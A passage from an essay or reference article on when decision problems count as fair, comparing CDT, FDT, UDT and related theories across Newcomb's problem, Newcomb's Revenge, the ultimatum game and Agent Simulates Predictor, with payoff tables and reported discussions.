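Drnickbone thought the most promising response was to redefine fairness to exclude these problems, but had no definition to propose. One candidate rule would make a problem unfair if it simulates a specified theory instead of the agent facing it. Newcomb's problem would remain fair, because its predictor models the agent facing it, but Problems 1 and 2 would be unfair.

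However, one can't always tell which theory a computation implements. The predictor might run a program that never mentions TDT but always makes the same choices as TDT, and no general method can determine whether two programs always give the same answers. The rule would also exclude ordinary games, such as a prisoner's dilemma against an FDT agent, because the game contains a computation of FDT even if nobody designed it with FDT in mind.

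The definition of fairness in provability logic doesn't exclude such problems either. A problem can give the best outcome to agents whose action differs from a chosen theory's, and the second-best to agents whose action matches it. The theory's action appears in the problem as a fixed list of sentences, so agents who act alike provably get the same outcome.

A stricter test could ask what each agent would have received if its theory had recommended something else. Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor would pass, because every agent would get $1,000,000 if its theory recommended one-boxing and $1,000 if it recommended two-boxing. Problem 1 would fail, because this is true only of TDT agents. Any other agent would get $1,001,000 if its theory recommended two-boxing.

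But a causal decision theorist wouldn't accept the figure of $1,000 for a TDT agent that two-boxes. The box is already full when the agent chooses, so under CDT the agent would get $1,001,000. The stricter test gives the intended verdict only on the assumption that changing a theory's recommendation also changes what simulations of it did. TDT and FDT include this assumption, but CDT does not.

Yudkowsky and Soares's footnote about Fiona, the FDT agent, suggests changing the comparison instead. Suppose in Fiona's game the agent must press one of two buttons, and only the button that a copy of Fiona doesn't press pays $100. Carl, a CDT agent, has a matching game built around a copy of him. The table assumes neither agent can randomise.

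| Agent | Act differently from Fiona | Act differently from Carl |
|---|---|---|
| Fiona | $0 | $100 if she works out Carl's choice |
| Carl | $100 if he works out Fiona's choice | $0 |

Carl may do better if both play the game built around Fiona, but both get nothing if each plays the game built around their own copy.

The same method reverses the ranking in Problem 1. Suppose the predictor simulates a CDT agent instead. It two-boxes, so the opaque box is empty and nobody can get more than $1,000. Each theory's followers then get from their own version what they would get in Newcomb's problem, which is $1,000,000 for TDT and $1,000 for CDT. (A CDT agent that thought it might be the simulation, and cared what the real agent received, could have a reason to one-box.)

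In Problem 2 the method gives no clear result. CDT recommends the box that holds the money, which is the box the agent is least likely to take. If the agent is sure it will take box 1, the money is in box 2. If it is equally likely to take any box, the money is in box 1, so CDT recommends taking box 1 for certain. No set of probabilities is stable, so CDT has no settled result to compare with TDT's 10%.

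Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for finding the matching version, which may not always exist. It is easy to find in Problem 1 because the predictor says which theory she simulated, and one can replace the name. The payoffs alone are not enough to find it, since Problem 1 has the same payoffs as a plain offer of two full boxes, which contains no theory to replace. One must also know how the payoffs came about, and the policy test uses that information only to establish that they depend on policy alone.

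### The rock in the ultimatum game

An opponent in a game can also discriminate between agents that act alike. *Ultimatum Game* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes the standard game with $10 at stake. In the symmetrical version in *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational*, each player names a whole number of dollars, at least $1. If the numbers add up to $10 or less, both players get what they named. Otherwise both get nothing.

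The opponent in the essay follows logical decision theory (LDT), a family of theories that includes TDT, UDT and FDT, and knows what it is playing against. If it faces a rock with "$9" painted on it, it can get at most $1, so it names $1 and the rock gets $9. An LDT agent in the rock's place would average at most $5, because the game is symmetrical and the two players have only $10 to share.

The LDT agent can't do better by imitating the rock. If it resolves to name $9, or builds a robot that always names $9, the opponent recognises that someone chose this demand to exploit it and names more than $1, so both players get nothing.

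| Who names $9 | Opponent names | Payoff for naming $9 |
|---|---|---|
| A natural rock | $1 | $9 |
| A robot built to win this game | More than $1 | $0 |
| An LDT agent imitating the rock | More than $1 | $0 |

All three have the policy of naming $9, but only the rock gets $9, so the game fails both the action test and the policy test. It also fails the all-problems test, because the robot could answer "$9" in every other problem, as the rock does. The rules are fair, since the payoffs depend only on the two numbers, but the opponent discriminates, as did the player who cooperated only with blue-eyed agents.

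People discussing the essay pointed to a milder response that Yudkowsky had proposed, in which the opponent accepts a deliberate demand for $9 with a probability just below 5/9. Whoever makes the demand then averages slightly less than $5 and gains nothing by it. This opponent still treats the robot differently from the natural rock, so the game still fails the fairness test.

In Problem 1, the simulated TDT agent does the same thing whoever the visitor is, whereas the LDT opponent changes its number according to where the demand came from. If the opponent responded only to the number demanded, and named $1 to anyone who would name $9, the game would pass the policy test. An LDT agent could then demand $9 and do as well as the rock, but such an opponent would be easy to exploit.

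One participant defended LDT, arguing that the game is unfair and that LDT is probably best on fair problems. The essay's author replied that if playing against an LDT agent is unfair, then LDT agents are not fair agents, and compared the defence to calling a hare the best racer in a race for tortoises. The reply is partly persuasive, because LDT agents can expect to meet one another and a theory should advise them when they do. But the game fails the fairness test because the opponent distinguishes between a natural demand and a deliberate one, and not every game between LDT agents depends on that distinction.

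The essay also argues that every agent does worse than some rival in some game. If an agent always yields to the rock, it averages at most $5 against its double, where the rock would get $9. If it sometimes refuses, it averages less against the rock than an agent that always names $1.

The participant who defended LDT added that nobody could profit from the rock's success. Someone who chose to send a rock because rocks get $9 would be making a deliberate demand, and the opponent would treat it as one. LDT therefore does no worse in this game than any other agent one could choose to send.

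Another participant questioned whether the rock is a player at all. A rock that nobody placed has no preferences and gains nothing from $9. If somebody did place it, that person is the real player, and the game began when they chose the rock. On this view, placing a rock makes the same demand as naming $9 in person, and the opponent treats the two alike. The natural rock is excluded from the comparison, so it no longer makes the game fail the policy test. But suppose a copying error produces a program that observes its opponent, wants money and always names $9. This program is as much an agent as the robot, and the opponent has the same reason to yield to it as to the rock, so the game fails the test again.

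## Prizes for behaviour in a different problem

A predictor can put an agent at a disadvantage by paying it according to what it would do in another problem, without checking its theory or simulating somebody else's. Schwarz's *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* (2022) describes such a case, called Newcomb's Revenge. A clear box holds $1,000, and the agent can take either an opaque box or both boxes. A demon has predicted what the agent would do in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. She has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted two-boxing, and nothing if she predicted one-boxing. The table assumes she is always right.

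| In Newcomb's problem | In Newcomb's Revenge | Payoff in Newcomb's Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | One-box | $0 |
| One-box | Two-box | $1,000 |
| Two-box | One-box | $1,000,000 |
| Two-box | Two-box | $1,001,000 |

Taking both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge adds $1,000 whatever the demon has done, and Schwarz expects everyone to do it. CDT agents then get $1,001,000, while EDT and FDT agents get $1,000 because they would one-box in Newcomb's problem.

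The case fails the policy test, since two agents can both two-box in it and get different amounts. It fails the action test for the same reason. It passes the all-problems test, because two agents that behave alike in every problem behave alike in Newcomb's problem, so the demon fills the box for both or for neither. (If she sometimes errs, she must be equally likely to misread each of them.)

The demon's rule doesn't refer to any decision theory. An alphabetical agent gets the million because it would two-box in Newcomb's problem, and someone who would one-box out of superstition finds the opaque box empty. A ban on predictors that look at an agent's theory would therefore not exclude Newcomb's Revenge.

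The same trick works against any theory, as Yudkowsky and Soares concede, so no theory can match every rival on every problem the all-problems test allows. They mention a game that punishes anyone who would take $100 in another of their dilemmas. CDT agents do badly in it, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't count that as evidence against CDT.

### Whether to become a one-boxer

Schwarz devised Newcomb's Revenge to answer a proposal about preparing for Newcomb's problem. He accepts the usual advice that people should bind themselves to one-box if they can do so before the prediction. Someone who has done this later carries out the plan without deciding anything, so Schwarz can still hold that nobody rationally decides to one-box. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn goes further and suggests that people should bind themselves even if they don't know whether they will ever face the problem. One argument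 for this is that one-boxers do better in Newcomb's problem and no worse anywhere else. Newcomb's Revenge is a counterexample to the claim that they do no worse elsewhere.

How much this matters depends on how likely each problem is. Suppose an agent will face Newcomb's Revenge with probability $r$ and Newcomb's problem otherwise, and the predictors never err. If it always two-boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, its average payoff in dollars is

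$$\text{one-box in Newcomb's problem: } 1{,}000{,}000(1-r) + 1{,}000r,$$

$$\text{two-box in Newcomb's problem: } 1{,}000(1-r) + 1{,}001{,}000r.$$

These are equal when $r$ is about 0.49975.

| Chance of Newcomb's Revenge | One-box in Newcomb's problem | Two-box in Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $900,100 | $101,000 |
| 50% | $500,500 | $501,000 |
| 90% | $100,900 | $901,000 |

Schwarz thinks we can't say which disposition would do better without more information about the world. A commenter on his post replied that people face Newcomb-like problems all the time, since others often judge their character to decide whether to trust them, while demons who reward the untrustworthy are rare. Schwarz answered that real people also care about integrity, reputation and each other, so everyday cases may not have Newcomb's payoffs. That would make real examples of both Newcomb's problem and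 Newcomb's Revenge rarer.

### Whether the two problems are equally fair

Schwarz also sees no reason to call Newcomb's Revenge less fair than the original. The demon favours agents disposed to one-box in the original and agents disposed to two-box in Newcomb's Revenge.

Newcomb's problem and Newcomb's Revenge both pass the all-problems test, and both are unfair by the causal standard, since the million is in place before the agent chooses. Only the policy test distinguishes them. Everyone who one-boxes in Newcomb's problem gets the million, but no choice open to the agent in Newcomb's Revenge is enough to get it.

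Reversing the demon's rule within Newcomb's problem shows why this difference matters. Suppose she fills the box if and only if she expects the agent to two-box in the problem it is facing. Every theory then recommends two-boxing, and everyone gets $1,001,000. A commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* made a similar observation, that FDT starts recommending two-boxing once a problem makes one-boxing a bad idea. FDT agents do badly in Newcomb's Revenge only because the demon looks at what they do in a problem where one-boxing pays.

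### The exchange of 2026

The case became part of a dispute about FDT in June and July 2026. In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) used a version with a single box. A predictor puts $1,000,000 in the box for anyone who would two-box in Newcomb's problem and leaves it empty for anyone who would one-box. The agent only decides whether to accept the box, which is free.

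The example is meant to refute the claim that FDT agents end up richest. Bentham's Bulldog expects the complaint that it is unfair, and replies that Newcomb's problem is unfair "in precisely this way", because it also ties the money to the agent's judgement about a decision problem. But in Newcomb's problem, that judgement is about the choice the agent is actually making.

Bentham's Bulldog also argues that FDT's defenders can't answer the objection by counting only the money that depends on an agent's decision algorithm. This is MacAskill's point that the theories disagree about what counts as doing well. The point is weaker against the policy test, which separates the two cases without relying on any theory's view of what depends on a choice.

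The single-box case can't show that one-boxing is the wrong choice in Newcomb's problem either. Bentham's Bulldog distinguishes dispositions that are good to have from acts that are rational, and by that distinction the case shows only that a disposition to one-box can be bad to have.

*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* defends FDT by looking at what the simulated agent knows. To find out what the agent would do in Newcomb's problem, the predictor simulates the agent and tells the simulation that it is facing Newcomb's problem. She tells the real agent that it is facing Newcomb's Revenge, so the same program can respond differently in the two cases.

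Suppose the agent knows in advance that the only real problem is Newcomb's Revenge. It then knows that only a simulation will hear the announcement of Newcomb's problem, and that two-boxing in response will fill the real box. The best policy is to two-box after either announcement, which pays $1,001,000. FDT recommends this policy, so FDT agents do as well as CDT agents. The essay concludes that FDT loses only if the predictor deceives the simulated agent into thinking it faces an ordinary Newcomb's problem.

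This conclusion is too strong, because the agent might know that both problems can occur. An announcement of Newcomb's problem could then be true, and the best response depends on $r$. If $r$ is 10%, FDT recommends one-boxing after that announcement. An FDT agent that faces Newcomb's Revenge will then get $1,000, while a CDT agent would get $1,001,000. The FDT agent hasn't been misled, since it knew that the announcement might be part of a simulation and how likely that was. It accepted a loss in Newcomb's Revenge to gain more in Newcomb's problem, and on average it gets $799,100 more than the CDT agent.

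The two problems together form a larger problem in which a policy covers both announcements. This larger problem passes the policy test, as counterfactual mugging does when it begins before the coin toss.

### Newcomb's Apology

The essay gives another argument, which allows that the predictor may deceive the simulation. In a mirror case called Newcomb's Apology, the predictor fills the opaque box if and only if the agent would *one-box* in Newcomb's problem. The real agent again does best to take both boxes. The essay gives the following scores, which are correct for predictors that never err.

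| Problem | FDT | CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Newcomb's Revenge | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Newcomb's Apology | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The author proposes weighting each problem and adding up each theory's weighted scores. Each theory gets a total of $1,002,000 from Newcomb's Revenge and Newcomb's Apology. If these two problems have equal weight, the theories tie on them, and FDT wins because of its $999,000 lead in Newcomb's problem.

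The argument for equal weights is that the two cases are symmetrical. But two problems can have mirror-image rules without being equally common. Let $w_N$, $w_R$ and $w_A$ be the weights of Newcomb's problem, Newcomb's Revenge and Newcomb's Apology. FDT has the higher total when

$$w_R - w_A < 0.999\,w_N.$$

Someone who thinks that vengeful demons far outnumber the other two kinds of predictor should therefore expect CDT agents to end up richer.

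Schwarz in effect pairs Newcomb's Revenge with Newcomb's problem instead. With equal weights, FDT gets $1,001,000 from that pair and CDT gets $1,002,000, almost a tie. Newcomb's Apology is a closer match for Newcomb's Revenge, because both pay for behaviour in another problem and both fail the policy test. A defender of FDT who excludes Newcomb's Revenge on that ground must also give up FDT's win in Newcomb's Apology.

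### Problems with different stakes

One reader of the essay could see why the real agent should know the full set-up, but not why the simulated agent should. If the simulation knew that its answer would be used in Newcomb's Revenge, it would in effect know that it was a simulation, so its answer would be a poor guide to what the agent would do in a real Newcomb's problem.

The reply was that neither the real agent nor the simulation knows which it is, but both have accurate probabilities. The reader answered that this would change the simulation's choice only if it had reason to think the real agent was probably facing Newcomb's Revenge. That is correct for the payoffs above, where the probability has to be nearly one half for the choice to change.

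With different stakes, a much smaller probability is enough. In an example from the same discussion, Mini Newcomb is Newcomb's problem with $1 in the clear box and $1,000 as the large prize. Bloody Revenge has $1,000,000 in the clear box and a prize of $1,000,000,000 for anyone who would two-box in Mini Newcomb. If Mini Newcomb is the only possible problem, FDT recommends one-boxing. But if the problem could also be Bloody Revenge, one-boxing in Mini Newcomb gains $999 there and loses $1,000,000,000 in Bloody Revenge. FDT recommends two-boxing in Mini Newcomb if Bloody Revenge has more than about a one in a million chance of being the real problem.

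The participant who gave this example concluded that FDT has no answer to Mini Newcomb in isolation, because one must first specify which problems may occur and how much weight each has. The participant apparently meant this to defend the essay's requirement that agents know the full set-up, but it also weakens the essay's table. The $1,000,000 for FDT in Newcomb's problem assumes that FDT agents one-box there, and they might not if they knew that Newcomb's Revenge had a large weight.

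An FDT agent that knew the weights would choose the policy with the highest weighted total. It could always copy what a CDT agent does, so its total would never be lower than a CDT agent's. This defence of FDT requires the agent to know the weights, but it doesn't need the symmetry argument. The sceptical reader asked why an agent should assume that its probabilities for such problems are accurate, and nobody in the discussion gave a way to find them.

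The policy test doesn't have this difficulty, because it depends only on what each policy would earn, not on which policy an agent should follow. Mini Newcomb passes and Bloody Revenge fails, no matter how likely each problem is.

Another commenter argued that the essay's assumptions remove the disagreement between FDT and CDT. If an agent can't tell whether it is the simulation, a CDT agent must consider that its choice might cause the predictor to fill the box. If it gives this a 50% chance, one-boxing gains $500,000 on average and costs $500. CDT then recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, so FDT no longer does better than CDT there.

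That argument works only if a simulated agent cares how much money the real one gets. Bentham's Bulldog denies that a self-interested simulation would care. Bentham's Bulldog also says we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, so a conscious agent knows it is real. But if the agent's choice depends on this knowledge, an accurate simulation must base its decision on the same belief, which is false in its case.

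### Whose beliefs must be accurate

Yudkowsky and Soares's definition requires accurate beliefs, which excludes cases where a liar swaps the prizes for two options. Someone discussing the essay pointed out that "Bad Decision Theory", which always does the opposite of what CDT recommends, would win in such a case.

Nobody misleads the real agent in Newcomb's Revenge in this way. It knows how the demon filled the box and takes everything it can get. The problem therefore satisfies the requirement of accurate beliefs, at least for the real agent. It is still unfair by Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, because the payoff depends on behaviour outside "the dilemma at hand".

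The demon may not need a simulation. Schwarz says only that the demon tried to detect what the agent would do, and she could work this out by reasoning about the agent's source code without running it. Nobody would then hear a false announcement, but FDT agents would still get $1,000. A rule against deceiving simulations therefore wouldn't exclude every version of the case.

Requiring all of a simulated agent's beliefs to be true would also exclude too many problems. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor who uses a simulation may tell the simulated agent that she has already filled or emptied the box, although she is still waiting for its answer. If the boxes are transparent, the simulated agent may see a million dollars that doesn't exist. Yudkowsky and Soares count Newcomb's problem as fair, so they can't impose this requirement.

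A weaker requirement would be that every agent, real or simulated, has accurate probabilities for what its answer will affect. Newcomb's problem can meet it, because an agent's answer affects the payoff in that problem whether the agent is real or simulated. Newcomb's Revenge doesn't meet it if the simulation is certain that its answer will affect a payoff in Newcomb's problem.

Whether fairness needs this extra requirement depends on the test. Newcomb's Revenge fails the policy test whatever the simulated agent believes. Someone who prefers the all-problems test but wants to exclude the version in which the simulated agent is deceived would have to extend the requirement of accurate beliefs to simulated agents.

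## Predictors that make mistakes

Most of the cases so far assume that the predictor never errs, or that she is equally likely to misread every agent. An error rate that is the same for everyone changes how much each policy earns, but it doesn't make a problem unfair. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right with probability $p$, whatever the agent chooses and however it thinks. In dollars, the average payoffs are

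$$\text{one-box: } 1{,}000{,}000p, \qquad \text{two-box: } 1{,}000{,}000(1-p) + 1{,}000.$$

One-boxers do better on average if $p$ is above 0.5005.

| Accuracy | One-box | Two-box |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 50.05% | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 60% | $600,000 | $401,000 |
| 90% | $900,000 | $101,000 |

Newcomb's problem passes the policy test however accurate the predictor is, because each act has one distribution of payoffs. This is true even at 50% accuracy, where the forecast is no better than a coin toss.

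Neal (2026) points out in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that EDT and CDT disagree whenever the predictor's accuracy is above the threshold. The threshold is $\tfrac{1}{2} + K/(2M)$, where $M$ is the large prize and $K$ is the small one, so it rises to 0.55 when the large prize is only ten times the small one. Nozick presumed that everyone would two-box if the predictor were right only 60% of the time, but Neal thinks many people would still one-box.

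FDT can also recommend one-boxing against a fallible predictor. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an imperfect model of the agent weakens subjunctive dependence without removing it.

The predictor may be better at recognising one choice than the other. Let $p_1$ be the chance that she is right about a one-boxer and $p_2$ the chance that she is right about a two-boxer. One-boxers do better on average if $p_1 + p_2$ is above 1.001. The problem still passes the policy test, because her accuracy depends only on what the agent chooses.

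A predictor's overall success rate doesn't determine her accuracy for each choice. Suppose 99% of people two-box and she predicts two-boxing every time. She is right 99% of the time, but every one-boxer gets nothing. Neal reports that the philosopher Isaac Levi thought this ambiguity left Newcomb's problem without a definite solution. Neal avoids it by specifying the predictor's accuracy for one-boxers and for two-boxers.

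### Which errors the policy test allows

A predictor can make any pattern of errors without making a problem unfair, as long as the chance of each forecast depends on the agent's algorithm only through its policy. If $f$ is a forecast, the condition is that for all agents A and B,

$$\pi_A = \pi_B \;\Rightarrow\; P(f \mid A) = P(f \mid B).$$

A problem that meets this condition passes the policy test if nothing else about the algorithm affects the payoff.

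For agents that randomise, the condition must cover the forecast and the act together. Suppose two agents each toss a coin to decide whether to one-box. The predictor can foresee how the first agent's coin will land but can only guess about the second's, and she fills the box half the time for each. The first agent is equally likely to get $1,000,000 or $1,000. The second is equally likely to get $1,001,000, $1,000,000, $1,000 or nothing. Both average $500,500, but their payoff distributions differ, so the problem fails the policy test.

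A predictor can read a policy correctly and still make a wrong forecast. In one of Neal's examples, half the agents one-box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. The predictor can tell the two groups apart perfectly, and she fills the box only for the first. She is therefore right about 80% of the agents who end up one-boxing and 80% of those who end up two-boxing.

Agents in the first group always find a full box and average $1,000,200, while those in the second always find an empty one and average $800. An agent that knew only the predictor's success rate might instead expect to average $800,000 by one-boxing and $201,000 by two-boxing. The problem passes the policy test because the two groups have different policies. Neal also finds that randomising may be the best policy against a predictor who combines the results of several unreliable simulations.

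### Agents that are harder to read

A problem fails the policy test if the predictor predicts some algorithms more accurately than others. For example, suppose she is right 99% of the time about agents that reason in short, plain steps, and 60% of the time about agents whose reasoning is long and complicated.

| Policy | Plain reasoner | Tangled reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | $990,000 | $600,000 |
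| Two-box | $11,000 | $401,000 |

One one-boxer can therefore average $990,000 while another averages $600,000. This problem also fails the all-problems test, because a programmer could rewrite a plain program as a tangled one that gives the same answer in every problem. Being hard to read lowers a one-boxer's average payoff by $390,000 and raises a two-boxer's by the same amount.

The predictor's record might not show that her accuracy depends on how an agent reasons. If plain and tangled reasoners are equally common among one-boxers and among two-boxers, she is right 79.5% of the time about each choice. A predictor who was right 79.5% of the time about every agent would have the same record, but the problem would then be fair.

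Neal requires that nothing people know about themselves changes how accurate they think the prediction is, given their choice. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, someone might suspect they belong to an unusual minority whose choices she can't predict. This is harder to believe if she is right 99.99% of the time.

Neal's requirement is different from the policy test. The example of plain and tangled reasoners can meet the requirement if nobody knows which kind of reasoner they are, but it fails the policy test. The example with two randomising groups passes the policy test but does not meet Neal's requirement, because an agent that has decided to one-box with probability 0.8 can work out that the box is full.

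Yudkowsky and Soares defend the fairness of Newcomb's problem by saying that an agent need only "predictably take one box" to get the million. "Predictably" could mean that the agent is certain to one-box, which depends only on its policy, or that this predictor can foresee it one-boxing, which also depends on how its algorithm works and how she makes forecasts. The tangled one-boxer is predictable in the first sense but much less so in the second. The defence works if the predictor predicts every agent equally well, as she does in Yudkowsky and Soares's model. Otherwise, two agents can be equally certain to one-box and have different chances of getting the million.

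The best policy for an agent may even depend on how easily a predictor can read it. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a version of mechanical blackmail in which the blackmailer has a 0.0009 chance of wrongly expecting an agent to pay. Refusers then lose $900 on average and payers lose $1,000, so FDT still recommends refusing. But if she misread one kind of refuser 1% of the time, refusing would cost those agents $10,000 on average, so if they knew this, FDT would recommend paying.

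### Agent Simulates Predictor

In Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent has enough computing power to simulate the predictor, but the predictor doesn't have enough to simulate the agent. The predictor relies instead on a general understanding of the agent's decision theory and computing power. Gary Drescher posed the case as a difficulty for UDT.

A UDT agent simulates the predictor and learns her forecast. It then treats the forecast as settled, so two-boxing looks $1,000 better either way. The predictor can follow this argument without simulating the agent, so she expects it to two-box and leaves the box empty. The agent gets $1,000. A simpler agent gets $1,000,000 if it one-boxes and the predictor can follow its reasoning.

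More predictive power hurts the UDT agent because once it knows the forecast, it no longer treats the forecast as depending on its choice. Something similar can happen in the symmetrical ultimatum game, where both players get nothing if their demands add up to more than $10. A person who knows the other player is an excellent predictor demands $9. The other player foresees this and demands $1, so the worse predictor gets $9. Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, believes that Drescher distilled his case from this game.

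*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* gives two formal versions in which the agent and the predictor both search for proofs. One uses Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers. The other uses ZFC, a stronger set of axioms that can prove that everything Peano arithmetic proves is true. The agent looks for a proof that one of its acts yields $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, and so on down, and performs the first act for which it finds such a proof. The predictor leaves the box empty if she can't prove what the agent will do.

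| Version | Predictor searches | Agent searches | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent trusts predictor | Peano arithmetic, proofs of any length | ZFC, proofs up to a fixed length | One-boxes, gets $1,000,000 |
| Agent simulates predictor | ZFC, proofs up to a fixed length | Peano arithmetic, proofs of any length | Two-boxes, gets $1,000 |

In the first version, the agent can prove that the predictor will foresee one-boxing if and only if the agent one-boxes. It can therefore prove that one-boxing yields $1,000,000, and it can't prove that either act yields more.

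In the second version, the agent has time to work out the result of the predictor's search. If the box is full, the agent can prove that two-boxing yields $1,001,000. If the box is empty, the agent can prove that two-boxing yields $1,000, and it finds no proof that either act yields more. It two-boxes in both cases. The predictor can prove this with her stronger axioms, so she leaves the box empty.

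A commenter noted that the agent can't prove from its own axioms that the predictor's axioms are consistent, so one could argue that two-boxing is right here. The commenter was still worried that the agent can prove one-boxing would yield nothing.

The first version passes the policy test because the predictor searches through proofs of any length. She eventually proves what any program chooses, provided it makes a choice, so she fills the box for every one-boxer. The second version fails because she checks only a finite number of proofs, so she must miss some of the infinitely many programs that one-box.

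| Agent in the second version | Act | What the predictor can prove | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxes for simple reasons | One-box | It will one-box | $1,000,000 |
| One-boxes after a very long calculation | One-box | Nothing | $0 |
| Simulates the predictor, as in the story | Two-box | It will two-box | $1,000 |
| Two-boxes after a very long calculation | Two-box | Nothing | $1,000 |

The case is unfair to the agent that one-boxes after a very long calculation, but not to the agent in the story. The predictor is right about the agent in the story, which gets the same $1,000 as every other two-boxer. However, one-boxing alone wouldn't win that agent the million, because the predictor would also have to prove that the agent would one-box.

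### Disagreement over whether the case is fair

Chris Leong raised this question in a 2019 online discussion, *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem*. He accepted that Newcomb's problem is fair because the prediction depends only on the agent's decision. He doubted that the same reasoning applied here, because the predictor can reliably foresee an agent's choice only if the agent's algorithm is simple enough. The two one-boxers in the table above support his doubt.

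Slepnev agreed that the case doesn't seem fair "in spirit", and it fits none of his three classes of fair problems. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, for example, the prediction comes from the agent's own program, so no agent is too complex to predict.

Jessica Taylor argued that the case looks fair if one imagines a long series of rounds. Computing power grows each round, so both the agent and the predictor can work out what happened in every earlier round. The predictor is a logical inductor, a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including ones about what other programs will do, and learns from experience. If an agent keeps following a policy, the predictor will eventually learn this, whatever the agent's source code, so Taylor concluded that only the policy matters.

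Her conclusion holds for the long run. In an early round, the predictor may still misread one of two agents with the same policy, so a single early round fails the policy test. The series can pass if the payoff is the average over an unlimited number of rounds. But repeating the problem also changes it, because one-boxing in one round can lead the predictor to fill the box in later rounds. Even a CDT agent then has a reason to one-box if it cares about those later rounds.

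Dai considered a problem fair if it captures some aspect of a real problem. He saw no reason to define a class of fair problems that leaves out Agent Simulates Predictor, because he thought a theory could do well on it without doing badly elsewhere. Leong suspected that doing well on such problems means doing badly on others. Dai replied that if one theory is good at these problems and another is good at the rest, one can combine them into a theory that tells an agent to work out which kind of problem it faces and then apply the appropriate one.

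This reply has a gap because the predictor must foresee what the whole program does, including the part that identifies the problem. If that part takes more computation than she can follow, she may leave the box empty even though the program then one-boxes.

Dai also thought it more useful to look for a theory that makes the best trade-offs across the problems agents will actually face. Leong answered that defining fair classes had been useful for theory, since one class led to CDT and another to TDT. He accepted that extra predictive power can hurt an agent, and called this "just life when interacting with other agents". In some games, being too rational gives the other players a reason to get rid of you. Leong and Dai can disagree about whether the case is fair even if they agree that it matters in practice.

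Another participant considered infallible predictors unfair because they are physically impossible. By that standard, a predictor that occasionally made mistakes would make Newcomb's problem fairer. But this objection is about realism, which the policy test doesn't require.

### Choosing strategies instead of acts

Taylor referred to asymptotic decision theory, a proposal for agents that use logical inductors. According to *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* (2018), the theory gets a repeated form of Agent Simulates Predictor right, while the standard way of choosing actions with a logical inductor doesn't.

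The standard agent occasionally tries an act at random, and the predictor isn't powerful enough to foresee these trials. While the agent mostly one-boxes, the box is full, so each trial of two-boxing earns an extra $1,000. The agent therefore two-boxes more and more often. The predictor comes to expect this, and the agent ends up with $1,000 a round.

An agent that follows asymptotic decision theory compares whole strategies. It starts with a finite list of models of the world, each of which takes a strategy and returns a payoff. It rejects any model whose payoff for the agent itself doesn't match what the agent gets, then uses the remaining model with the highest payoff. The accurate model returns $1,000,000 a round for always one-boxing and $1,000 for always two-boxing, so the agent learns to one-box. This method can fail badly with an infinite list, because there may always be another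 model that predicts a large reward next time.

The original account of asymptotic decision theory called a problem fair if all agents that select the same action get the same result. The later write-up rejects this definition because it admits problems like drnickbone's, in which the predictor simulates a named theory. It suggests calling a problem "regret-free" if the agent would gain nothing by optimising for some imaginary world instead of the real one. This excludes problems where the predictor always simulates the same theory, but admits those where it simulates whichever agent is choosing.

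The author also explains that this definition isn't good enough for general use because it refers to one particular kind of agent, so a regret-free problem can still punish agents that follow a different theory. If each agent had its own version of the definition, intuitively fair games could count as unfair to simple agents.

An earlier proposal, *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017), has the agent choose a policy early in its reasoning. In Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent could commit to one-boxing before working out the forecast. The timing is difficult because the agent's beliefs are still chaotic if it chooses too early, but if it waits too long, it may already know things that its choice of policy should ignore. An early choice may also be easier for a weak predictor to foresee, since it takes the agent less computation.

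## Predictors that read correlated features

A proxy predictor forecasts an agent's choice from a feature correlated with that choice, while a simulating predictor runs or models the agent's decision process. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* describes a proxy predictor who knows only that Scots tend to one-box in Newcomb's problem and the English tend to two-box.

Suppose 1,000 Scots and 1,000 English people face the problem, and 90% of the Scots and 10% of the English one-box. The predictor fills the opaque box for every Scot and for nobody else.

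| | One-box | Two-box |
|---|---|---|
| Scots | 900 people, $1,000,000 each | 100 people, $1,001,000 each |
| English | 100 people, $0 each | 900 people, $1,000 each |

The predictor correctly predicts 90% of the one-boxers and 90% of the two-boxers. One-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers $101,000, the same as they would against a predictor who simulated the agents and misread each one 10% of the time.

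The simulating predictor's problem passes the policy test. The nationality version fails it, because a Scot who is certain to one-box gets $1,000,000 while an English person who is just as certain to gets nothing. It also fails the action test and the all-problems test, since a Scot and an English person can act alike here and in every other problem. Two predictors can therefore have the same record even though only one of them treats agents fairly.

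The proxy predictor's accuracy for each choice also depends on the mix of people playing. With 1,800 Scots and 200 English people, she is still right 90% of the time overall, but she is right about 98.8% of one-boxers and only 50% of two-boxers.

Counting nationality as an outside chance event wouldn't be enough to make the problem fair. As with the smoking lesion, every agent would also have to be equally likely to be Scottish, and nationality would then no longer predict anything.

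### Whether to one-box against a proxy

MacAskill uses the example against FDT. The predictor doesn't run or represent the agent's algorithm, so on the most natural reading FDT treats the correlation as merely statistical and recommends two-boxing. MacAskill thinks most ways of predicting people are like this. If so, FDT recommends two-boxing in most versions of the problem that was supposed to motivate it. He doubts that the intuition for one-boxing ever depended on how the predictor works.

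Several commenters replied that two-boxing is correct here. One pointed out that no English person leaves with the million, so an English one-boxer just gives up $1,000. A Scottish one-boxer also gives up $1,000, because Scots find a full box whatever they do. The commenter added that EDT might also recommend two-boxing, because someone who knows they are English already knows that the box is empty. EDT recommends one-boxing only to people who know the overall figures but don't know their own nationality, or don't know that the predictor uses it.

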